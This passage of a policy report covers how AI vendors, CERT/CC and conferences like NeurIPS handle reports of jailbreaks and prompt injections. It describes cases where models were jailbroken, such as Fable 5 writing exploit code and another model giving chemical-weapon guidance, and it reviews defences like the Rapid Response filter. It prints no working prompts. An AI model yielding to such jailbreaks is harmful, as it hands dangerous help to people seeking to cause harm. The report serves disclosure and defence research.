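CERT/CC's note on two jailbreaks leaves readers unsure who is still at risk. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it printed only DeepSeek's statement and did not say which services had changed. It listed DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although the note's description includes DeepSeek among the affected services. The other six companies' status was "unknown" for both jailbreaks. Microsoft, which runs Copilot, has no entry, and the note has no CVE identifier. Administrators can usually use an ordinary software advisory to check whether a particular version is safe, but they cannot do that with this note.

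CERT/CC delivered the reports, so the problem was the response to them. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case of the same problem. Boucher and colleagues reported an attack on several companies' commercial language models but received little response, and most of the companies made no fix at the time. The disclosure newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) argues that universal jailbreaks should be treated as coordination problems, not as one vendor's bugs.

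Coordination should be easier in one respect than it was for Meltdown, because each AI company can block a jailbreak on its own service, whereas the chip and operating system companies needed one another's work to finish their repairs. But one company's fix doesn't protect the others, and a person seeking prohibited content can move to the service with the weakest protection. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, reports that in tests under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300.

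### Whether vendors can fix a jailbreak during an embargo

An embargo makes sense only if the vendor can use the time to repair something. Google doubts that this applies to jailbreaks, which it left out of the AI bug bounty it announced in October 2025. The company said that a bug bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*), and it asks people to use the feedback tools inside its products instead. It has also said that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted in Barton-Cooper and Gleave).

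Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a vendor block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The evidence comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. The researchers placed a filter in front of each of three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to check incoming requests. They then attacked the models with six known jailbreak strategies and tested how well five defences adapted when given a small number of successful attacks.

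In the best defence, another language model wrote imitations of each observed jailbreak, up to 1,000 per strategy, and the researchers retrained the filter on these together with harmless requests. After one real example of each strategy, the success rate of those strategies fell by an average of 99.6%. The success rate of variants that the filter had not seen fell by 93.6%. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate was about 12% without the imitations and 1.3% with them.

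These results support the claim that a few examples can be enough, but they come from a laboratory test in which the researchers chose the variants themselves. A real attacker can keep changing an attack until it gets past the new filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may be able to design around it. They also note that the vendor must first learn of the jailbreak, and that a quick response is not enough where a single answer could cause great harm.

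In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's deployed model Fable 5. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality quickly enough. It then trained a new classifier, an automated filter, to block the reported technique. By 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, the classifier blocked it in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

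The company took at most 18 days after the order to produce a fix, well within a typical embargo. But the fix, a classifier, also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, not adaptations of it. Peng and colleagues' filter was weaker against adapted attacks.

New jailbreaks have continued to appear after such repairs. In late 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found that safeguards had improved but that it could still bypass them in every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). CybersecAsia reports that in 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours, and that OpenAI gave the next model, GPT-5.6, extra layers of detection. By August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could cite a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6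 Sol to help with cyberattacks. That model's safeguards held in FAR.AI's tests, so a good result on a fixed set of tests does not rule out a successful attack by someone else.

Google and its critics are partly talking about different repairs. Making a model resistant to jailbreaks in general takes long-term work, and Anthropic says that complete resistance is "probably impossible". Blocking one reported jailbreak is a much smaller task, and the evidence so far suggests that a vendor can often do it in weeks. CVD has never required general resistance. Browser vendors want to hear about each flaw, even though patching it leaves others in place. Google's argument is therefore a weak reason to refuse reports, but a good reason not to expect a permanent fix.

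Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have said that bug bounties could help with attacks on AI safeguards, as disclosure does for ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Communications of the ACM quotes Mrinank Sharma, a co-author of the *Rapid Response* study who led Anthropic's safeguards research, as saying that no security system is perfect. He has described the aim as making jailbreaks take so much effort that most people give up. By that standard, a fix can be worthwhile even if a determined expert eventually gets around it.

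Training data extraction is harder to repair. The memorised text stays in the model's parameters, so the vendor has to rely on refusals and filters or withdraw the model until it is retrained. Ahmed and colleagues do not establish whether the vendors whose systems were still vulnerable after 90 days had tried and failed to stop the extraction or had not tried.

### Whether users receive the fix

Models that run on the vendor's own servers have an advantage over most software because any change the vendor makes to the model or its filters reaches everyone who uses that service. Microsoft's customers, for example, had nothing to install after EchoLeak. Attackers also have no patch to download and compare with the old version, although they can still probe the service to see what it now refuses. Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a patch so that users could install it, but researchers have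 little reason to wait when the model is hosted.

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, also called weights, for anyone to download and run. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can release a safer version, but it cannot change or recall the copies that people already have. People can also train their copies further, which is called fine-tuning, and may remove the safeguards altogether.

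Software has a similar problem because many people never install patches. But they are usually the ones in danger, so they have a reason to update when they hear about a flaw. With a jailbreak, the person running the model may want the prohibited answers. That person gains nothing from a safer version and can keep the old one indefinitely.

This matters more as open-weight models improve. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time and about eight months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. *Policy Pulse* concludes that disclosure programmes must now account for fine-tuned copies that nobody controls. *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, a forum post by Mcmurchie (2026), adds that later progress in safety does not reach models already released, while some of their capabilities, particularly in biology, may be just as dangerous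 years from now.

If a prompt injection affects an assistant built on an open-weight model, the assistant's developer can often stop the leak by changing the surrounding software rather than the weights. Memorised text, however, remains in every copy of the model. Ahmed and colleagues describe earlier work that extracted entire books from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. Model extraction is not a concern for open-weight models because their parameters are already public.

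An embargo on a jailbreak of an open-weight model can give companies that host the model time to add filters to their services. Copies on private machines will not get a fix however long the researchers wait. Whether the researchers should then publish the attack is a separate question, and much disputed.

### Scoring severity

CVSS scores a vulnerability by how an attacker reaches the system and how the attack affects its confidentiality, integrity and availability. These criteria suit EchoLeak, in which an outsider could obtain a company's data by sending an email, but not most jailbreaks, which may not harm the system. The damage from a jailbreak depends on what the user does with the answer and on whether the same help was available elsewhere.

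CERT/CC called the two jailbreaks in VU#667211 "of low severity on their own" but warned that the risk was greater because they affected so many services.

The Fable 5 case produced a much sharper disagreement. The US government considered the Amazon report serious enough to restrict the model, while Anthropic considered the bypass minor because it had unlocked only routine defensive work. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all of them could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. The company acknowledged that the industry had no agreed scale comparable to CVSS for rating jailbreaks, and it has since drafted one with other companies for cyberattack-related jailbreaks.

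The draft measures a jailbreak partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, so a score can fall even if the model has not changed. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

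## How AI companies receive reports, and on what terms

More than a third of AI vendors give outsiders no way to report attacks. Most of the largest developers either refuse reports of jailbreaks or attach conditions that can stop the researcher from publishing.

### The policies of 264 vendors

In a study that appeared at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, Piao and colleagues took their sample from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research company. The lists cover nine kinds of AI product, and the 264 vendors range from developers of large models to companies that sell data science platforms. For each vendor, they searched bug bounty platforms, the standard files in which websites publish security contacts, and the wider web, then checked the company's own site. They found 168 policies, divided each into elements such as scope, rewards and legal protection, and analysed the passages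 about AI by hand. They also compared archived versions to see when companies first mentioned AI.

The other 96 vendors, 36% of the sample, had no channel for security reports, not even a contact address. Of the full sample, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave little more than an address. Among model providers, the companies that jailbreak researchers usually study, only 8% lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms.

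Besides counting the 18% of vendors that mention AI risks, Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46) tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, just add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, kept AI problems out of the main programme but offered a separate, unpaid channel.
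- Silent vendors (115) have a way to report flaws but have not updated their policies to cover AI.
- Restrictive vendors (103) either reject AI reports or have no channel.

The last label is a little misleading, because only seven of the 103 companies had refused AI reports. The other 96 had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Companies whose policies do not mention AI flaws may also be more open to reports than they look. The policy of Cursor, a coding tool, did not mention them, yet the company patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. But a researcher cannot tell from such a policy whether the company will welcome a report.

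Policies that do mention AI flaws mostly accept the ones that resemble ordinary security breaches. Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies placed each type in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
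| False statements by the model (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and the categories overlap. A jailbreak usually produces harmful output, so a company's answer may depend on which of the two terms the researcher uses.

Eight vendors excluded problems without a demonstrable impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a language model. Five cited poor reproducibility, four thought the risk was low and two said they could not patch the flaw. Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That may be true of the software, but it leaves out anyone the user goes on to harm.

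Vendors that mention AI tend to have better policies in general. Of their policies, 65% included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of other vendors' policies. Of the 33 bounties that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### What the largest developers accept

Piao and colleagues' record of policy changes ends in August 2025, and several large developers have revised their terms since then.

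OpenAI has separate rules for different kinds of flaw. Its policy for ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks. Under this policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and asks the finder not to share the details while it works on a fix, which has no time limit. OpenAI and the finder agree a publication date afterwards. OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE identifiers for flaws on its own servers, so even a serious flaw in hosted ChatGPT might never appear in the public CVE catalogue.

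In March 2026 OpenAI added a public bounty for safety problems. SecurityWeek reports that it runs on Bugcrowd under much the same rules as the company's security bounty. The bounty accepts prompt injections that make a victim's assistant leak private information or take a harmful action, provided that the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). This threshold makes reports easier to verify, but it is high. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which worked about half the time, would have been a borderline case. The threshold also excludes an attack that hijacks one assistant in ten, which could still do a lot of damage if thousands of assistants read the planted text.

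Jailbreaks are outside this bounty too, although OpenAI may reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. OpenAI handles biological jailbreaks in a private programme. In July 2026, it made that programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

Google's AI bug bounty excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to SecurityWeek. For the flaws it accepts, the top reward is $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses (TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two feedback tools that Google recommends for jailbreaks, a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content and a form for reporting unlawful material. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak worked, and neither guaranteed a response.

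Meta accepts some reports of AI flaws but excludes jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI's bounty also excludes problems with its models, which it refers to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is a single report, though a very serious one.

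Anthropic has more reporting channels than the other companies, and the terms vary by channel. Its general security bounty, in the May 2026 version, excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic promises participants an acknowledgement within three business days and says it fully supports their right to publish. It also asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has confirmed in writing that they may. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, so Anthropic in effect controls the publication date. A team that published after 90 days without confirmation would break these terms. The terms do allow researchers to report similar flaws to other companies.

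OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two of these five companies with dedicated channels for jailbreaks:

| Channel | Who may report | NDA | Publication | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Yes | The NDA covers all findings | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Invited researchers | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent | Up to $25,000 (2025) |
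| Anthropic, universal biological jailbreaks | Anyone, by public form | None stated | No terms stated | None stated |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Anyone | No | After agreeing the timing | None |

The two NDAs are very broad. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic's agreement, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that neither agreement clearly lets a researcher warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

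They also write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak directly to developers. That is slightly too strong, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a public form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. But the form does not cover chemical or nuclear weapons, or jailbreaks that work only on a narrow set of questions, and Anthropic does not promise in that document to reply.

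### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic's open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks followed a dispute with the US government. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order did not explain the security concern in any detail.

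Anthropic understood that the government's concern was the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. It complied with the order but objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic argued that if the government applied that standard to every company, nobody could release a new leading model. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

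On 12 June Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed had found a few known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added the case in which the model had written exploit code, but still considered the jailbreak minor. Outsiders had no common scale for checking either the company's judgement or the government's.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the controls ended. In its coverage of the end of the controls, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would open a programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, and was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

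The new channel has the most permissive terms of any that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after coordinating the date with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. However, it pays nothing, and in August it covered only Fable 5.

In July Anthropic published a draft of the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

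- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If the score is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.
- Breadth measures how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
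- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. The assessor can raise that level, for example if the company has no quick way to stop the jailbreak, but cannot lower it.

Scoring discoverability gives researchers an odd incentive, because those who keep a technique confidential may get a lower rating and a slower fix. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but the zero is right only if nobody else has found the same technique.

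Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale because one of their main complaints is that companies grade jailbreaks by rules researchers cannot see. But Anthropic still grades the reports it receives, and the scale applies only to cyberattacks, with no equivalent yet for weapons.

They also argue that Anthropic opened the cyber channel because of outside pressure, and that the severity of the risk does not explain why its weapons bounty stays closed. The timing supports them, because Anthropic announced the channel on the day the controls ended. But a better reason for treating the two subjects differently is that a company can patch a software vulnerability once it learns of it, while the public cannot defend itself nearly as easily against a biological weapon. Anthropic argues that responsible disclosure of software vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. This difference is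 a strong reason to keep prompts and answers about weapons secret, but a much weaker reason to forbid a researcher to say, once a jailbreak is fixed, that it existed and how long the company took to fix it.

### Why companies want secrecy

The usual reason for secrecy is that a leak before a flaw is fixed can help attackers. OpenAI gives this reason in its policy on security flaws, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept it for jailbreaks. This reason justifies an embargo until the fix, but both companies' NDAs go further.

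A closed programme is also easier to run. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the company limits its weapons bounty to invited researchers to give them timely feedback. The bounty began with safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released, and companies ordinarily keep unreleased products secret. The programme later moved to a new model, Claude Opus 4, and a flaw in a product on sale affects many more people than a flaw in an unreleased one.

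Companies that exclude jailbreaks altogether from their bug bounties usually argue that bounties suit flaws with a direct fix. OpenAI has made this argument about problems with its models in general, and Google has made it about harmful content. However, vendors can often block a particular jailbreak within weeks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect two further motives, embarrassment and fear of liability, which companies have less reason to state openly. A successful jailbreak is embarrassing for a developer that advertises its safeguards, and a written record that the developer knew of a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that this could deter developers from documenting risks. As evidence that companies worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers'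 liability for mass harm. OpenAI later withdrew its support. The testimony is evidence of a motive, but it does not establish that any company ignored a report for that reason.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep more freedom to publish for themselves when they find flaws in other companies' software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually seeks the vendor's consent before publishing, but it may publish without consent if the vendor does not respond or seems unlikely to act. It also generally stays out of other companies' bug bounties. Anthropic sets vendors the deadlines described earlier and aims to publish when they expire, even if there is no patch. These policies cover software flaws, which vendors can usually repair more completely than jailbreaks. Still, both companies recognise that a finder sometimes needs to publish without the vendor's permission, and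 neither gives that right to participants in its weapons-related bounties.

Strict terms may also drive researchers away. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, users of the forum Hacker News complained that the NDA would silence participants and leave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one user who works in the area and thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of what skilled researchers do, but many jailbreakers already publish on X instead of using a company's programme. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

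### Legal exposure and safe harbour

Reporting a jailbreak can also put the researcher at risk. Companies' usage policies forbid seeking harmful content, so a researcher may break the rules just by testing whether the model will provide it. A report then gives the company a written record of the violation. The company could threaten legal action or close the researcher's account, which would end the study.

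In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make a legal promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for it. The technical promise matters because a company can close an account much more quickly and cheaply than it can bring a lawsuit.

Many companies now offer something like the legal promise, at least for ordinary security research. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others. Vendors with more developed policies were more likely both to mention AI and to include such a clause. The study did not test whether the 2024 proposal had any effect.

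A company's promise not to sue researchers may not protect jailbreak research. In its general bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith, but it alone decides who has done so. Jailbreaks are outside the scope of that bounty, so it is unclear whether the promise covers them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise the same problem for any company that excludes jailbreaks from its security programme. Anthropic's guidelines also require participants to test for the sole purpose of finding flaws and reporting them to Anthropic, a condition that a team also writing a paper may not meet. The promise does not mention account suspensions.

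A company could fix most of this by extending its safe harbour to anyone who reports a jailbreak through one of its official addresses, whether or not it pays for such reports. It could still exclude people who publish or use harmful material. If it worries that criminals would pose as researchers, it can require a prompt report, which a criminal has little reason to send.

### Standard reports and a clearinghouse

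A researcher with a jailbreak that works on several models currently has to deal with each company's form, scope and terms. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected.

In July 2026 a team from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released the reporting tool FLARE-AI, whose code is open source. It sends reports into CERT/CC's existing coordination process, so the finder does not have to locate the right person at each company. The tool cannot make companies respond, though. DeepSeek was the only company to provide a statement for CERT/CC's 2025 note on two jailbreaks.

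Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want the companies to change their terms first. An NDA would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also notify governments and other affected companies at any time. The companies would publish their grading rules and preferably let an independent expert hear appeals. They would also keep reporting channels open all year and cover more kinds of harm.

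The companies would also share jailbreaks and defences with one another. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* supports this idea, arguing that developers need a process for disclosing significant risks to each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to say publicly how much they use the agreement.

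For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. A researcher would verify their identity and submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would grade it on a common scale, with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish and would pay them a reward from a fund supported by the companies. It would also release statistics on how many jailbreaks it received and how quickly each company fixed them.

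This would fix the main defects of the present system, since no company could grade its own failures or keep a finding secret forever. But the clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, some related to weapons, and a breach could be worse than a leak from any single company. It would also depend on the companies for money and cooperation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so the authors know the field well but have a stake in the outcome.

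A US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has agreed to take part. The company has also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. These arrangements would give officials earlier warning than they had in the Fable 5 case, but they do not give independent researchers a right to publish.

### Sending the example paper to companies A, B and C

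The example team should write to all three companies on the same day, before it signs anything. Each message can describe the type of attack, give the 60% success rate and propose a publication date 90 days away. The team can withhold the prompts until it has a secure way to send them and knows what terms apply.

Company A is the easiest to report to. It accepts the report without an NDA, and if its terms resemble those of Anthropic's cyber channel, the team can share the finding with B and C and publish after agreeing on a date with A. The team should ask early what happens if they can't agree on a date, because A could otherwise delay the paper almost as effectively as an NDA would.

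Company B offers a bounty in return for an NDA. If the contract resembles OpenAI's, it will cover the prompts and the findings. Leaving B's results out of the paper might not solve the problem, because the same prompts work on A and C, and publishing them could reveal what the team had submitted to B. The team could ask B to exempt the team's earlier work, its reports to other companies and a general description published after 90 days. If B refuses, the team can turn down the bounty and send the details to B's ordinary security contact. B may give the report less attention, but the team keeps the right to publish.

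Company C has declared jailbreaks out of scope. The team should send the report to C's safety address anyway and keep a copy of the report and any reply, since an automated reply may be the only evidence that C received it. If nobody responds within a week or two, the team can use FLARE-AI to bring in CERT/CC. NeurIPS expects authors to follow the owner's disclosure procedure where there is one. If the team submits the paper there, these records will help it explain what it did about a company that had no procedure for jailbreaks.

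The team also has to decide how to treat C's customers if A and B fix their models and C does nothing. It could publish the overall results on day 90 and withhold the prompts that still work on C's model. Reviewers would have less evidence to check, but C could not block the paper by doing nothing.

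## Ethics review at NeurIPS and other machine learning conferences

Researchers who have reported an attack to vendors must still satisfy the conference reviewing their paper. NeurIPS has a one-sentence rule on reporting in its Code of Ethics, and whether anyone checks that authors followed it depends heavily on which reviewers are assigned.

### From checklist to decision

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS took submissions until 6 May and announced decisions on 24 September. Authors must complete a checklist of 16 questions, and the chairs reject any paper that lacks one without sending it to review. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and can add a short justification. NeurIPS shows the answers to technical and ethics reviewers and publishes a final version of the checklist with the paper.

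The NeurIPS checklist covers reproducibility, access to code and data, compliance with the Code of Ethics, harm to society and safeguards for risky releases. It has no question about notifying vendors, so authors who have never thought about disclosure can complete it without a reminder. Authors who have reported an attack to a vendor can say so under the question on the Code of Ethics or the one on harm to society, which suggests remedies such as publishing defences along with attacks.

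Technical reviewers worked from 29 May to 25 June. They can penalise a careless attack paper without involving an ethics reviewer. NeurIPS reserves the two highest overall scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations and lists unaddressed ones as a possible reason for the lowest. A reviewer who thinks the authors should have warned a company can therefore give a low score, and the paper may be rejected without reaching an ethics reviewer or being counted as an ethics rejection.

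Reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics review. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its Evaluations and Datasets track, which handles benchmarks and data, to do this only if the work raises an ethical issue and they don't feel able to judge its severity or suggest a remedy. If the remedy is clear, they put it in their ordinary review. A security expert who notices that nobody told the vendor about an attack might therefore ask the authors to do so, while a reviewer from another field might flag the same paper or miss the problem.

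Ethics reviewers had from 6 to 20 July to complete their reviews, with an emergency period for late requests until 13 August. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each reviewer to take up to five papers and warned that the first week overlapped with ICML, another large conference. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) asked reviewers to decide whether the flagged concern was valid, whether there were others, and whether the authors had done enough about them, which did not require removing the risk completely.

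Authors saw their reviews on 22 July, had five days to reply and could continue the discussion until 3 August. They could not upload a revised paper, but they could say in their reply that they had since contacted a vendor. The area chair then considered both the technical and ethics reviews and made the decision with more senior chairs.

NeurIPS describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". The committee rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation, and in past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and the ethics reviews of an accepted paper become public only if its authors agree. This protects authors from embarrassment over a false alarm, but it also makes it hard for later researchers to find out what ethics reviewers have asked for in attack papers.

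### How often reviewers flag papers

The number of flagged papers has grown faster than the conference. These figures come from the 2021 retrospective and from counts that NeurIPS (2023) and NeurIPS (2024) published:

| Edition | Submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
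| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% |

The number of papers flagged in 2022 is uncertain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), written by the chairs who ran that year's process, gives 500 instead of 474. For 2025, NeurIPS (2025) reported 641 ethics reviewers and 21,575 submissions but not the number of flagged papers.

Figures on rejections are much scarcer. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji et al., 2021) reports that the chairs rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds, because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. They conditionally accepted eight others, requiring specific changes, and all eight were eventually accepted. The separate datasets track rejected one more paper partly for ethical reasons. In 2022 the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance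 for four dataset papers and left the decision to that track's chairs.

Most flagged papers have nothing to do with attacks. Reviewers flagged 395 main-track papers in 2023, 91 of them for "privacy and security", a category that also includes problems such as missing consent. However, Bengio and colleagues' list of common problems in 2021 includes attacks tested on publicly deployed systems without adequate disclosure before publication. The problem therefore predates ChatGPT and jailbreaks. They criticized the missing disclosure, which suggests that the chairs did not object to attack research itself.

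Whether a paper gets an ethics review depends partly on chance. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Across the whole conference, 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer.

When two ethics reviewers read the same paper in 2021, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed about whether there was one in another 26%. Some of the false alarms came from technical reviewers who flagged a paper because they disliked it or found its results poorly presented, so the lower acceptance rate of flagged papers (16%, against 25.6% overall) does not show that a flag hurts a paper's chances.

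The chairs found some overlooked papers by searching submissions for keywords. In 2021 they searched for retracted datasets and work on generating faces or voices, and in 2022 for surveillance and facial recognition. They could just as easily search for "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", which would send attack papers to ethics review whoever their technical reviewers were.

That would add to the workload, though. If each flagged paper in 2024 had two ethics reviewers, as in 2021, the 377 volunteers had about five papers each, and Bengio and colleagues found that judging a paper properly often meant reading all of it. At FAccT (2026), a smaller conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, the programme chairs study each flagged paper to confirm the concern before deciding whether to add reviewers. Doing the same at NeurIPS would remove many false alarms, but the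 chairs would have to look at nearly a thousand papers.

### What the disclosure clause leaves open

Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, authors whose papers reveal a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's "responsible disclosure procedures". This works well for a case like EchoLeak, where the owner accepts reports, fixes the flaw and lets the finder publish, but less well for jailbreaks.

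It is unclear how binding the clause is. The code's preamble refers to practices that authors must adopt, but the clause uses "should" and appears in a part that begins by proposing "some reflection and actions". In principle, the penalties for violating the code include loss of publication status and a report to the authors' institutions. The chairs seem unlikely to impose these penalties for notifying a vendor late, but a team that deliberately concealed an attack on a widely used product would be at greater risk.

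The clause also covers only a "security vulnerability", and several companies say that a jailbreak isn't one. Authors could use that argument to justify not reporting a jailbreak to anyone, but it would be a poor excuse because the rule's purpose applies equally to any jailbreak that the owner could block.

If the owner has no disclosure procedure, as with more than a third of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, the code, read literally, requires nothing of authors. NeurIPS does not require them to contact the company anyway or involve a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and it does not specify how long they should wait for a reply.

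If a company's disclosure procedure excludes jailbreaks, authors could claim to have followed it by sending nothing. A stricter reviewer might expect them to try the company's safety address or feedback form. The conference's wording allows either reading, so authors are better off sending a report, which takes little time and satisfies both kinds of reviewer.

NDAs create the most serious conflict. If the owner's only procedure for reporting a jailbreak is a bounty with an NDA, authors who follow it may lose the right to publish their paper. Submitting the paper could also breach the NDA, which may not make an exception for reviewers even though NeurIPS binds them to confidentiality. NeurIPS probably did not mean to give companies a veto over papers about their products. Reviewers can reasonably accept a report sent to the vendor's ordinary contact address instead, though the code does not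 guarantee that they will.

The clause has no timetable either. Authors could notify a vendor the day before submission, or the day before publication, and still say they followed its procedure. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, by contrast, ties notification to a date in its reviewing schedule. A similar date at NeurIPS would be easy to check, and the checklist already has a place to ask about it.

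### Reproducibility and illegal activity

Under the same code of ethics, any submission should include enough information for others to reproduce its results, which gives authors a reason to release more. The obvious way to comply in a jailbreak paper is to print the prompts.

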